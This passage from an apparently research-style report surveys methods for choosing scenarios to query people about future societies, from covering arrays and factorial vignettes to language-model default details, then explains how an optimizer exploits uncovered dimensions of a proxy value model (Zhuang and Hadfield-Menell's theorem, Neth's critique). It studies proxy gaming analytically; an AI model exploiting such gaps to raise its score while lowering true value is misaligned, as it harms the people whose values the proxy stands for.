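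If the list grows to the 13 most consistent cells, another set of four becomes possible. Its mean consistency is higher (2.42 versus 2.33), but its two weakest members score only 2, so the program keeps the original selection. Apart from ties, a solution with the smallest possible number of cells stays optimal however long the list becomes, so planners can stop once they find one. Seeve and Vilkkumaa also used their method to choose scenarios for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization.

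The graded scale has an advantage for anyone collecting queries because averaging lets other pairs compensate for a low score. In the Norwegian defence matrix, by contrast, a single doubtful pair was enough to remove an invasion of the whole country. But averaging can also let real contradictions through. A ten-factor cell with one pair at −3 and the other 44 at 2 has a mean of 1.89, which looks fine. Seeve and Vilkkumaa allow a score of minus infinity for pairs that should rule out a cell, which would suit logical contradictions.

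The guarantee about levels applies only to levels that appear in the list of most consistent cells. A list of 1,000 cells from a matrix of a million could omit a level that fits poorly with everything else. The strangest futures are the most likely to be left out, although planners can lengthen the list to include them.

Aalto and colleagues avoid levels because dividing a factor into levels can be fairly arbitrary. They treat each factor as a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, where −2 and 2 stand for extreme outcomes and 0 for the expected one. Experts estimate one correlation for each pair of factors, so ten factors need 45 estimates, compared with 720 pair judgements for a matrix with four levels per factor. The scenarios lie along the principal components, the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation.

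Choosing scenarios along the principal components of the factors saves work, but it favours futures in which the factors move together as expected. Suppose that wealth and political freedom have a correlation of 0.8. A scenario two standard deviations along the first component has both factors 1.9 standard deviations above average, which describes a very rich and very free world. A scenario two standard deviations along the second component can have wealth 0.6 standard deviations above average and freedom 0.6 below, which describes a mildly prosperous and mildly unfree world. Neither scenario describes a very rich dictatorship.

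### Including every pair of levels

A set of scenarios can include every level and still leave out many combinations of levels. The electricity company's three factors form 33 pairs of levels, and the four chosen scenarios contain only 12 of them. For the town, two scenarios include every level, one with all five features and one with none, but comparing them reveals only the sum of the five weights.

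A covering array is a set of scenarios that includes every combination of levels for any t factors, where the planner chooses t. Software engineers use covering arrays to plan tests, as NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.) With t = 2, six towns are enough for the five factors:

| Town | Residents vote | Common property | Most people work | Live past 120 | Over a million people |
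|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | No | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Town A is "no" for every factor, and each factor is "yes" in a different set of three of the other five towns. Any two factors then appear in all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Town A has "no" for both. Two sets of three towns out of five must share at least one town, which has "yes" for both. Since the two sets are different but the same size, each also contains a town that the other lacks, which gives "yes" with "no" and "no" with "yes".

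There are ten ways to choose three towns out of five, so the same method works for up to ten yes/no factors with six towns. Four towns are enough for at most three factors. Each of the four combinations of any two factors then has to appear exactly once, so every factor is "yes" in two towns. Swapping the labels "yes" and "no" for some factors can make the first town "no" for every factor, and all the combinations are still covered. Each factor is then "yes" in two of the other three towns, and there are only three ways to choose those two, so a fourth factor would have to copy one of the first three.

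The town's five factors have 40 pairs of levels. The selections so far include the following numbers of them:

| Selection | Towns | Pairs of levels included |
|---|---|---|
| One town with all five features, one with none | 2 | 20 |
| The four stories from the two-by-two table | 4 | 32 |
| Four towns that are all at least 3 apart | 4 | 36 |
| Six different cells drawn at random | 6 | 34 on average |
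| Towns A to F | 6 | 40 |

Random draws do nearly as well here because every cell is equally likely to be drawn. Draws from a pool of written descriptions would do worse. In a pool where each factor takes its usual level 80% of the time, six draws have only a 22% chance of including any given pair of unusual levels.

If the set includes every pair, people will see each one, but their ratings may not show which pair they are reacting to. Suppose people dislike large towns where most people don't work, so they rate towns B and C badly. B and C are also the only large towns where residents vote, so a value model could fit the ratings just as well by predicting that people dislike large towns with voting. Asking about a version of town B without voting would distinguish the two explanations.

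Planners who can make 16 queries could instead use every town with an even number of "yes" answers. These towns include every combination of any four factors, because the fifth can always be set to make the number even. If the ratings have no noise and no three factors interact, they determine a baseline, all five weights and the effects of all ten pairs of factors.

The reduction in tests is much larger for big matrices. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values, which allows 10²⁰ combinations. Covering every pair of inputs takes at least 100 tests, because any two inputs have 100 combinations of values, and one program does it with 180. Covering every combination of four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests and in practice perhaps 20,000. According to NIST, the number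 of tests grows in proportion to vᵗ × log n for n factors with v levels each, so it rises slowly with n but much faster with t, the number of factors covered together.

### How many factors interact in real failures

Whether pairs are enough depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. Software engineers have records of this, and Kuhn and colleagues count the conditions needed to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

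Kuhn and colleagues review several collections of failures and add 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. In recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures. Testing pairs was less effective on parts of the software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it exposed over 80% of certain planning errors but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. None of the failures they reviewed needed more than six conditions.

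The same researchers report similar results elsewhere. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults, depending on the study. For the browser and the server, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) estimate that covering all combinations of four values would detect more than 95% of errors. NIST reports that in several studies, tests covering combinations of four to six values found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, though this doesn't guarantee the same result for other programs.

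These records probably understate how often many factors interact. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls included enough detail to count the conditions, and failures that are hard to reproduce are the most likely to lack that detail. *The Relationship between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* suggests that such complex bugs involve more interacting factors. The records also exclude failures that nobody has triggered yet.

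Counting conditions also doesn't measure how much choosing combinations carefully helps, since a larger set of tests will usually cover more and find more bugs. A fair comparison would need sets of the same size. For the device with 20 inputs, 180 random tests would include about 84% of all pairs of values, while the covering array is guaranteed to include all of them. The other 16% would matter a lot if one of them caused a serious failure, but a team that switched from random tests to an array of the same size should not expect to find several times as many bugs.

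The explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 shows another limit. Kuhn and colleagues classify it as a single-condition failure, because a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4 was enough to cause it. A test plan whose levels came from Ariane 4 flights would have missed it even if the plan covered every combination of those levels.

Judgements of futures may not behave like software. People might find a town acceptable with any four of five features but intolerable with all five, and covering every pair of features would then tell us little. The software records give some hope that interactions among many factors are rare here too, but researchers would have to check this by asking people about futures.

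### Scenarios in which a plan fails

Choosing scenarios by distance, levels or pairs treats all differences between them as equally worth covering, but policy analysts often care more about the futures in which their plan would fail. A guide to the technique called *Scenario discovery* describes a policy's vulnerabilities as the conditions under which it misses its goals or does much worse than the best alternative. To find these conditions, analysts simulate the policy under many conditions, then look for a compact description of the cases in which it fails.

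In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) search for small sets of scenarios that both expose vulnerabilities and differ from one another. They apply this approach to climate-resilient infrastructure in Africa's Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins, adding the criteria one at a time to see how each affects the selection.

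The town example shows why both criteria are useful. Suppose a proposed pension system collapses in the eight cells where people live past 120 and most of them don't work. Selecting for diversity alone might include only one or two of these cells, while selecting for vulnerability alone might include several that are nearly the same. Using both criteria could select two very different towns where the system collapses, such as a small one with voting and common property and a large one with neither.

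*Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, a study in water and environmental modelling, used diversity and policy relevance to choose the scenarios under which it searched for good policies. Searching under these scenarios gave planners a wider variety of trade-offs to choose from than searching under a single reference scenario.

This idea is harder to apply to a value model. A simulation can calculate whether a reservoir runs dry, but finding out whether a future is bad requires querying people. Until they answer, the value model's own scores are the only readily available estimate, and they may be wrong. High-scoring cells are still good candidates for queries, because an optimizer would choose them.

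### One scenario for each reachable outcome

Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, selects scenarios that events could lead to from the present. An analyst lists the types of event, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The analyst also states what each actor wants and names the drivers, the factors whose final values distinguish one outcome from another. Polyscene then searches for chains of events up to a maximum length, called the budget. In each chain, actors must act for a reason, every event must connect to the rest of the story, and the outcome must differ from what the organisation expects.

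Polyscene returns one scenario for each combination of driver values that such a chain can reach. It doesn't rank outcomes by probability, so familiar futures get no preference. It gives a stronger guarantee than a distance rule, since no reachable outcome is missing, but the guarantee holds only for events in the analyst's model and within the budget.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested it on relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With a budget of five events, only eight of the 32,768 combinations were reachable:

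| Wars in the scenario | Wars among these that occurred by 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran–Israel | Iran–Israel |
| Iran–US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Ukraine | None |
| Iran–Ukraine and Iran–US | Iran–US |
| Iran–Israel and Iran–US | Both |
| Russia–US | None |
| Iran–US and Russia–US | Iran–US |
| Russia–Ukraine | Russia–Ukraine |

The scenarios put five pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that actually fought. Choosing five of the 15 pairs at random would include those three only about 2% of the time. This comparison makes the result look more impressive than it is, because Abdelwahed and colleagues built the model after the wars had happened, and they don't present the comparison as an independent test. They also counted any exchange of strikes as a war, even one that lasted two days, and the initial data already listed Iran as hostile to both Israel and the United States.

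The set also missed the Russia–Ukraine war's overlap with each of Iran's wars, since no scenario with five events contains such an overlap. This miss was clearly due to the budget, because a budget of seven events raises the number of outcomes to 11, and one of the three new outcomes combines the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars.

The second test considered a European manufacturer that receives parts from Asia through the Suez Canal. The drivers were whether the canal was closed, whether shipping lines had diverted, and whether the manufacturer had stopped a production line. Polyscene found three outcomes: a closed canal, diverted ships, or both. The canal closed and ships diverted in March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given ran aground, but the researchers don't count this as a success because they had used the event to set their thresholds. Ships diverted again from December 2023,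 after attacks in the Red Sea. In January 2024, Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted work at European plants because parts and materials arrived late, but none of the scenarios included a production stop.

Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute this miss to the budget of five events. In their model, a stop requires six earlier events: a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from the manufacturer's stock. But a budget of seven still gave only the same three outcomes, so their results don't show how large a budget would have been needed.

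Allowing more events in a scenario cannot help when the model lacks the one that is needed. During a drought that reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by train. The model had no railway, so Polyscene could not produce the train journey and instead routed the ships around the southern end of South America.

Polyscene also left out causes that the model did contain. The model's events included attacks on ships and drought, but Polyscene attributed the diversions at Suez and Panama to accidental blockages that the authorities later cleared. It returns only the first chain of events it finds for each outcome, and a blockage was enough to make the ships divert. A planner deciding how many spare parts to keep may not care about the cause, but people judging how good a future is might care a great deal, and the drivers do not record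 whether it was an accident or an armed attack.

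## Turning a matrix cell into a question people can judge

People have to picture a town to judge how good the cell "votes: yes; common property: yes; most people work: no; long life: yes; over a million people: no" is, and every real town has far more than five features. A description of the town has to mention who cleans the streets, what children learn, how the police behave and hundreds of other things, or leave readers to imagine them. Survey researchers usually write a vignette, a short description in which they vary a few factors and keep the rest of the text the same.

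### Factorial vignettes and conjoint designs

A factorial vignette study starts from the full set of combinations, which for the town is 32 vignettes. If that is too many, researchers use a fraction chosen so that no two factors are correlated. Eight towns are enough to estimate the town's five weights. They cover all eight combinations of voting, common property and long life. Most people work exactly when a town has both voting and common property or neither, and the population exceeds a million exactly when a town has both voting and long life or neither. Each factor is then "yes" in four towns, and each of the four yes/no combinations of any two factors appears in two towns.

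The drawback is that work now coincides with a combination of two other factors, voting and property. If people like voting and common property only when they come together, the fitted model's estimate of the effect of work will include part of that preference.

A conjoint design relies on chance instead. A computer sets every factor of two towns at random, and a judge picks the better town. The average effect of a factor is a difference between two shares:

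effect of common property = (share of towns with common property that judges chose) − (share of towns without it that judges chose)

If the shares are 60% and 40%, the effect is 20 percentage points. The computer sets each factor independently, so the two groups of towns are alike on average in every other listed factor. With 1,000 towns in each group, the standard error is about 2 points, whether the design has 5 or 50 factors.

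An average effect depends on which towns are included. Suppose common property raises a town's chance of being chosen by 40 points in small towns and lowers it by 40 in large ones. The average effect is zero if half the towns are small and 24 points if 80% are small, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of this kind used a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes failed and someone was bound to die. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma had two groups of up to five characters each, and visitors chose which group to spare. The dilemmas differed in nine factors, six of which described the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the car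 had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

These choices allow about 26 million dilemmas, so each received about one and a half decisions on average, far too few to draw conclusions about any single dilemma. But with random assignment, every decision helps estimate the average effects of the factors it involved.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared if they were young. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

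Awad and colleagues acknowledge that they left out uncertainty. Every dilemma stated as certain who the characters were and who would die, though a real car could not be sure of either. They call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project tractable. As a result, neither the 40 million decisions they collected nor another 40 million of the same kind would provide direct evidence of how people would weigh a 10% risk to a child against a 50% risk to an adult.

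### Details nobody chose

The Moral Machine could show its dilemmas as simple pictures, but a town in 2080 has to be described in prose, and the writer fills in missing details with whatever comes to mind. Most writers would probably assume, without thinking about it, that residents can come and go freely. All 32 narrated towns would then allow this, and the panel would never judge a town that doesn't.

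Language models have strong defaults of this kind. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked each of four models for a story 5,000 times, with no further instructions. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half of the stories had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias, a name about 900 times as common there as in contemporary novels. For the one model with public training data, under 4% of the stories used in the later stages of training contained any of the 11 words, so it would have been hard to guess these defaults from the training data.

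A request for a town with five specified features leaves less room for variation than "write a story", but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts. An early test on futures gave a similar result. In *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, Kozachek (2023) asked for one-sentence scenarios about European ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-4's published examples for all three years are about renewable hydrogen.

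There is more disagreement about how similar model-written texts are overall. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models may add little variety.

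Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers look worse than they are. Using the same embedding model, they found that answers to the same prompt typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same prompts would be.

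Counting how often a particular detail appears avoids having to interpret similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Anyone preparing queries could count how many narratives about towns mention a wall, a permit or a way out.

### What a default does to the value model

A default that stays constant across all the vignettes leads to different errors from one that varies with a listed factor. Suppose voting adds 1 point to a town's true value and locked gates subtract 6. One writer leaves the gates open in every town. Another associates a lack of voting with dictatorship, and locks the gates in exactly the towns without voting. The judges are accurate, and the value model has a weight for voting but none for gates.

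| Town | True value | Score if all narrated towns are open | Score if only towns without voting are locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, no voting | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Open, voting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Locked, no voting | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Locked, voting | −5 | 1 | 1 |

With the first writer, the weight on voting and the scores of open towns are correct, but the model doesn't account for gates, so it overrates every locked town by 6 points. With the second writer, the weight on voting is 7 instead of 1 because it includes the effect of open gates. The model therefore wrongly rates open towns without voting as bad, and it gives a locked town the top score if it holds elections.

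A detail that only partly follows a factor causes a proportionate error:

fitted weight = true weight + (effect of the detail) × (difference in how often it appears)

If the gates are open in 95% of the narrated towns with voting and 75% of those without, the weight on voting becomes 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2.

Fixed templates don't prevent scenario length from varying with complexity. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, had language models write 4,238 business scenarios at three levels of complexity, using a template with 14 fields. More complex scenarios were also longer, and the correlation between complexity and length was 0.86 even after controlling for the requested level. A study that used these scenarios to measure how complexity affects decisions would partly measure the effect of length.

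### Getting a language model to vary the details

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness to the human ratings used in training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, they tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. If the reward includes α times the logarithm of a text's original probability, training changes the probabilities of equally good texts as follows:

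new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model originally left the gates open in 80% of towns, and γ is 3. The odds of 4 to 1 become 64 to 1, so 98.5% of towns now have open gates. A mild preference for the familiar can therefore turn a common detail into a nearly universal one.

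Their remedy is to ask for several answers at once, each with its probability. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly for one answer. The gain may not come from the probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds that just asking for all the answers together works about as well or slightly better.

Repeating the same request is much less useful. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which a model played five people and answered the same 20 opinion questions 50 times as each person. In 57 of the 100 combinations of person and question, all 50 answers were the same. For the town, it would be safer to have the model list possible rules about leaving and have a random number generator pick one for each vignette.

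Banning the usual default tends to create a new one. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tried several ways of varying character names, using 20 models and 44,782 stories. When they banned the overused names, the models settled on other names, many of them invented. A better method had three steps:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders for the names.
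2. It proposes several sets of names, with a probability for each.
3. A program picks a set at random, giving less weight to names that have already appeared often.

This cut the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name from 7.3% to 0.4%. A similar program could use a placeholder for the gates and count the open and locked ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues say creative diversity beyond names remains an open problem.

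### Crossing thousands of values

A long list of factors leaves fewer details to chance. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs, about 3% of all possible pairs. For each pair, language models wrote a user request that forced a choice between the two values.

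Many of these requests were too neutral to be difficult, so the writing models also produced two slanted versions of each, one favouring each value. The researchers used three models because each tended to write about different topics. After they removed refusals and incomplete texts, over 410,000 scenarios remained. In one of them, a user asks for an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters.

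Twelve models then answered every request, and another step scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The standard deviation of the scores measured disagreement, which was substantial in more than 70,000 scenarios. The researchers removed near-duplicates with a version of greedy k-center that gives priority to disputed scenarios. They chose k-center because it keeps outliers.

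Disagreement was a good indicator of problems in the specification. By majority vote, three AI evaluators found that all five OpenAI models broke OpenAI's specification in 9.7% of the most disputed scenarios and 0.7% of the least disputed. Any two evaluators agreed only about 70% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an accident.

The same approach could find informative queries about futures, but it would need human judges, since Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used language models at every stage. It would also need a way to handle refusals. Tripling 150,000 requests should have given 450,000, but up to 40,000 were missing, many of them on sensitive topics. In a set of futures, the missing ones could easily be the worst, much as when analysts delete bad futures in a consistency check.

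### What people can judge

Adding detail to a vignette leaves less for readers to imagine but makes it harder to judge. In a subset of 220 scenarios, Doleh and colleagues found that AI judges tended to agree less about the more complex ones (a correlation of −0.44 between complexity and agreement). People may cope differently, though they too can lose track of a long description. Strange futures are hard to judge even when the description is short, because nobody knows what it is like, for example, to share a town with five generations of living ancestors. Familiar futures are easier to judge but often less informative. ReQueST, a method from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, handles this trade-off explicitly.

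The answer options also affect which preferences people express. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, repeated a simplified version of the Moral Machine with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When other participants could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. A value model trained on the forced choices would have learned a preference that almost nobody expressed when equal treatment was an option.

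Awad and colleagues point out in a published reply that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not the third. A second study by Bigman and Gray described equal treatment in less flattering terms, and support for it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions. It also recruited different people, so wording may not explain the whole drop. In that study, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

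The reply also reports results from 585,531 Moral Machine users who could adjust a slider for each factor, with equality in the middle. Their strong preferences for sparing humans, more lives, the young and lawful pedestrians remained. Only the preference for high-status characters clearly gave way to equality. But each slider started near the position implied by the user's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to leave it there.

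### Finding out what judges assumed

Judges may use a listed factor to infer details that the vignette never mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied surveys that ask whether to attack a country that is developing nuclear weapons. Calling the country "a democracy" also changed people's beliefs about where it was, so their answers partly reflected its imagined location. Similarly, readers of a vignette about a town without voting may picture locked gates, which would affect the fitted weights as if the vignette had mentioned them.

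Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking judges what they assumed about the background and comparing the answers between versions. For the town, the question could be whether residents are free to leave. If 95% of those who read about a town with voting say yes, and 75% of those who read about a town without voting do, this difference in assumptions produces the same 1.2-point error as in the earlier calculation. Li and Gulotty, in *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*, also suggest checking whether people took in the information.

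Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways to prevent such inferences:

- Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract did not work.
- Stating background details worked for those details and others closely tied to them, but no further.
- Giving the listed factor a random or accidental cause tended to reduce inferences about everything else, though it can raise other problems.

For example, the town's founders could have drawn lots to decide whether to hold elections. Readers would then have less reason to associate the lack of voting with dictatorship, but the odd origin story may also affect how they judge the town.

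Another check is to state a detail to a random subset of judges and withhold it from the rest. PoliSciData's *Identify Direct Effects in Survey Experiments Without Risky Assumptions* summarizes this design. Suppose a town's average rating is 7 out of 10 when the vignette says that residents can leave, 1 when it says they cannot, and 6.4 when it leaves this out. If unsure judges weight the two ratings by how likely they think each case is, the 6.4 implies that they thought residents were 90% likely to be able to leave, because 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4.

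Randomizing the gates across the set of vignettes also keeps the estimates of the other weights unbiased. In the earlier example, if a coin flip decides whether each town is locked, the estimated weight on voting is 1 on average, even if nobody records the result of the flip. Recording it also lets the value model learn the 6-point penalty.

A more open-ended check is to have ten people write up the same cell independently and to collect many ratings of each version. This can catch details that nobody has thought to ask about. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, something outside the five factors matters to the judges, and comparing the highest- and lowest-rated versions may reveal what it is. But the comparison cannot show that the gates matter if all ten writers leave them open.

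## Why covering chosen dimensions does not bound an optimizer

If all ten writers leave the gates open, a panel can judge all 32 cells accurately and still give no information about locked towns. An optimizer can still lock the gates, so covering every combination of the five factors doesn't limit how bad the highest-scoring town can be on the sixth. This conclusion depends on four premises, in which x stands for the covered dimensions, z for the uncovered ones, and v(x, z) for the true value of a future.

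1. True value depends on z as well as x.
2. The queries vary x, while z stays at a default or follows x.
3. Nothing else determines the value model's scores at other values of z.
4. The optimizer can change z, and can reach a higher score by doing so.

The judgements then reveal true value only for futures where z is at its default or usual setting. A value model can match every judgement and still score a future with a different z far too high, and the optimizer's search leads toward such futures.

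### What changes if a premise is false

Suppose the uncovered dimension is the colour of the town's buses. Few people would care, so leaving it out of the value model causes no serious error, whatever colour the optimizer picks.

The queries could also include open and locked versions of the same towns. If the value model has a feature for gates, fitting it to people's judgements would estimate how much they dislike locked ones. But some comparisons have to pair an open town with a locked one, because the weight on gates cancels out when both towns are open or both are locked. A DPP on the five factors would never select the open and locked versions of the same town together.

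A value model that starts from a pretrained language model might give locked towns low scores even though nobody has judged one. Those scores would come from the model's earlier training, since the judgements don't determine them.

Finally, the optimizer might be unable to lock the gates, for example if it only sets the town's taxes, or locking them might not raise the score. If the gates had no effect on the five factors, locked towns would be no more common among the winners than among the candidates. But in the town example, locking the gates keeps the population above a million, which the panel liked, so the search favours it.

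### Three attributes that share a budget

Competition for resources gives an optimizer a more general reason to change z. Suppose a town has 12 units of resources to divide among three attributes, a, b and c, and its true value is

log₂(a) + log₂(b) + log₂(c)

Doubling any attribute adds one point. A panel compares towns that differ in a and b but all have c = 4, so log₂(c) cancels out of every comparison. A value model that scores towns by log₂(a) + log₂(b) predicts all of the panel's answers perfectly. An optimizer then moves resources from c to a and b:

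| a | b | c | Value model's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.64 | 5.64 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| 5.875 | 5.875 | 1/4 | 5.11 | 3.11 |
| 5.992 | 5.992 | 1/64 | 5.17 | −0.83 |

Starting from the first row, optimization helps until the town has four units of each attribute, which is the best possible division. After that, the score keeps rising while true value falls. The last step in the table raises the score by 0.06 points and lowers true value by almost 4 points. As c approaches zero, true value falls without limit, though the score never exceeds 5.17. More judgements about a and b could not prevent this, because the value model already predicts those judgements perfectly.

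### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under fairly general assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and true utility is continuous and rises whenever any of them rises.
- Resources are limited. Every state of the world has a cost, which is continuous and rises with every attribute, and only states within a fixed limit are feasible.
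- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The optimizer maximizes a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those.

Their first result is that if the optimizer settles on a state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the optimizer could lower one of those attributes slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score.

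This need not be a disaster, because the lowest value of an attribute might be tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition on the set of states that meet the resource limit and have true utility of at least u, ignoring the attributes' lowest values. This set must be compact, which here means closed and bounded, for every u. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction breaks the resource limit or brings true utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes true utility down to any level, however low, as long as some missing attribute can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on how the optimizer searches.

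The budget example satisfies the condition if we measure each attribute by its base-2 logarithm, so that c = 1/64 becomes −6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its true utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. The best state has 5 units of each, for a utility of 20. If the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, its utility is 16. If no attribute can go below zero, optimizing a proxy made of revenue and engagement then leads to about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two, for a utility of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot every pair of proxy attributes, and with each pair, utility eventually falls below its starting value.

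Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that optimization will do harm, because the missing attributes may be unable to fall far. If c cannot go below 1 in the budget example, the optimizer ends with 5.5, 5.5 and 1, for a true value of 4.92. That is worse than the best division, but better than the true value of 3 in a poor town that starts with 2 units of each. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, yet a proxy can fail on a scale from 0 to 10.

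Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, requires that some missing attribute is currently above its lowest value, and that every feasible state in which it is at its lowest is worse than the present. If both hold, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result implies that optimization that runs to completion leaves the world worse off. This condition is much easier to apply to the town, because a panel could say whether any town that nobody may ever leave, however rich, would be better than the one they live in now. But someone has to think of the freedom to leave before they can ask the panel about it.

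These results describe where optimization ends, but Neth points out that they don't show how fast it gets there. A weak optimizer might stop near the point shown in the second row of the table and do only good.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider people who replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the optimizer could destroy a lot of c for a tiny gain in a before anyone reacted. The only safe choice is then to switch the optimizer off immediately. To get a positive result, they assume that the optimizer gives up c only when it needs to in order to get more a or b. People should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those where one more unit of resources would add the most true value. Near the current state, any gain in such a proxy is also a gain in true value.

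In the budget example, sensitivity is inversely proportional to the amount. With 2 units of a, 2 of b and 8 of c, one more unit of a or b is worth four times as much as one more unit of c, so a proxy made of a and b is a good choice. With 4 units of each, the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer applies.

People can do better still if the optimizer also keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant. They can choose the most and the least sensitive attributes as the proxy, let the optimizer trade one for the other, and repeat. Suppose the state starts with 1 unit of a, 3 of b and 8 of c, for a true value of 4.58. Trading c for a gives 4.5, 3 and 4.5 units, which raises the true value to 5.92. Trading a for b then gives 3.75, 3.75 and 4.5 units, which raises it to 5.98. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions, the process converges to the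 best state, which has a true value of 6 in this example.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and that they used a proxy because they couldn't. A less demanding rule is to stop whenever things get worse. People then need to judge only roughly whether true value is rising or falling, but the damage may appear late or have some other cause. The rule is even harder to apply to plans for 2080, since nobody can observe true value falling in a future that has only been described.

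### How often the data contain what the optimizer produces

In reinforcement-learning theory, coverage has a different meaning. It compares how often a system produces an outcome with how often that outcome appears in the data. Write p(y) for the first frequency and q(y) for the second. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the largest ratio p(y)/q(y) over all outcomes, which is at least 1. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, mostly use the average ratio over the outcomes the system produces:

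C = sum over y of p(y)² / q(y)

This number limits how much an optimizer can magnify a value model's errors. Let e(y) be the size of the error on outcome y. The average error on what the system produces is the sum of p(y) × e(y). Writing each term as (p/√q) × (√q × e) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under the optimizer ≤ √C × (root-mean-square error on the data)

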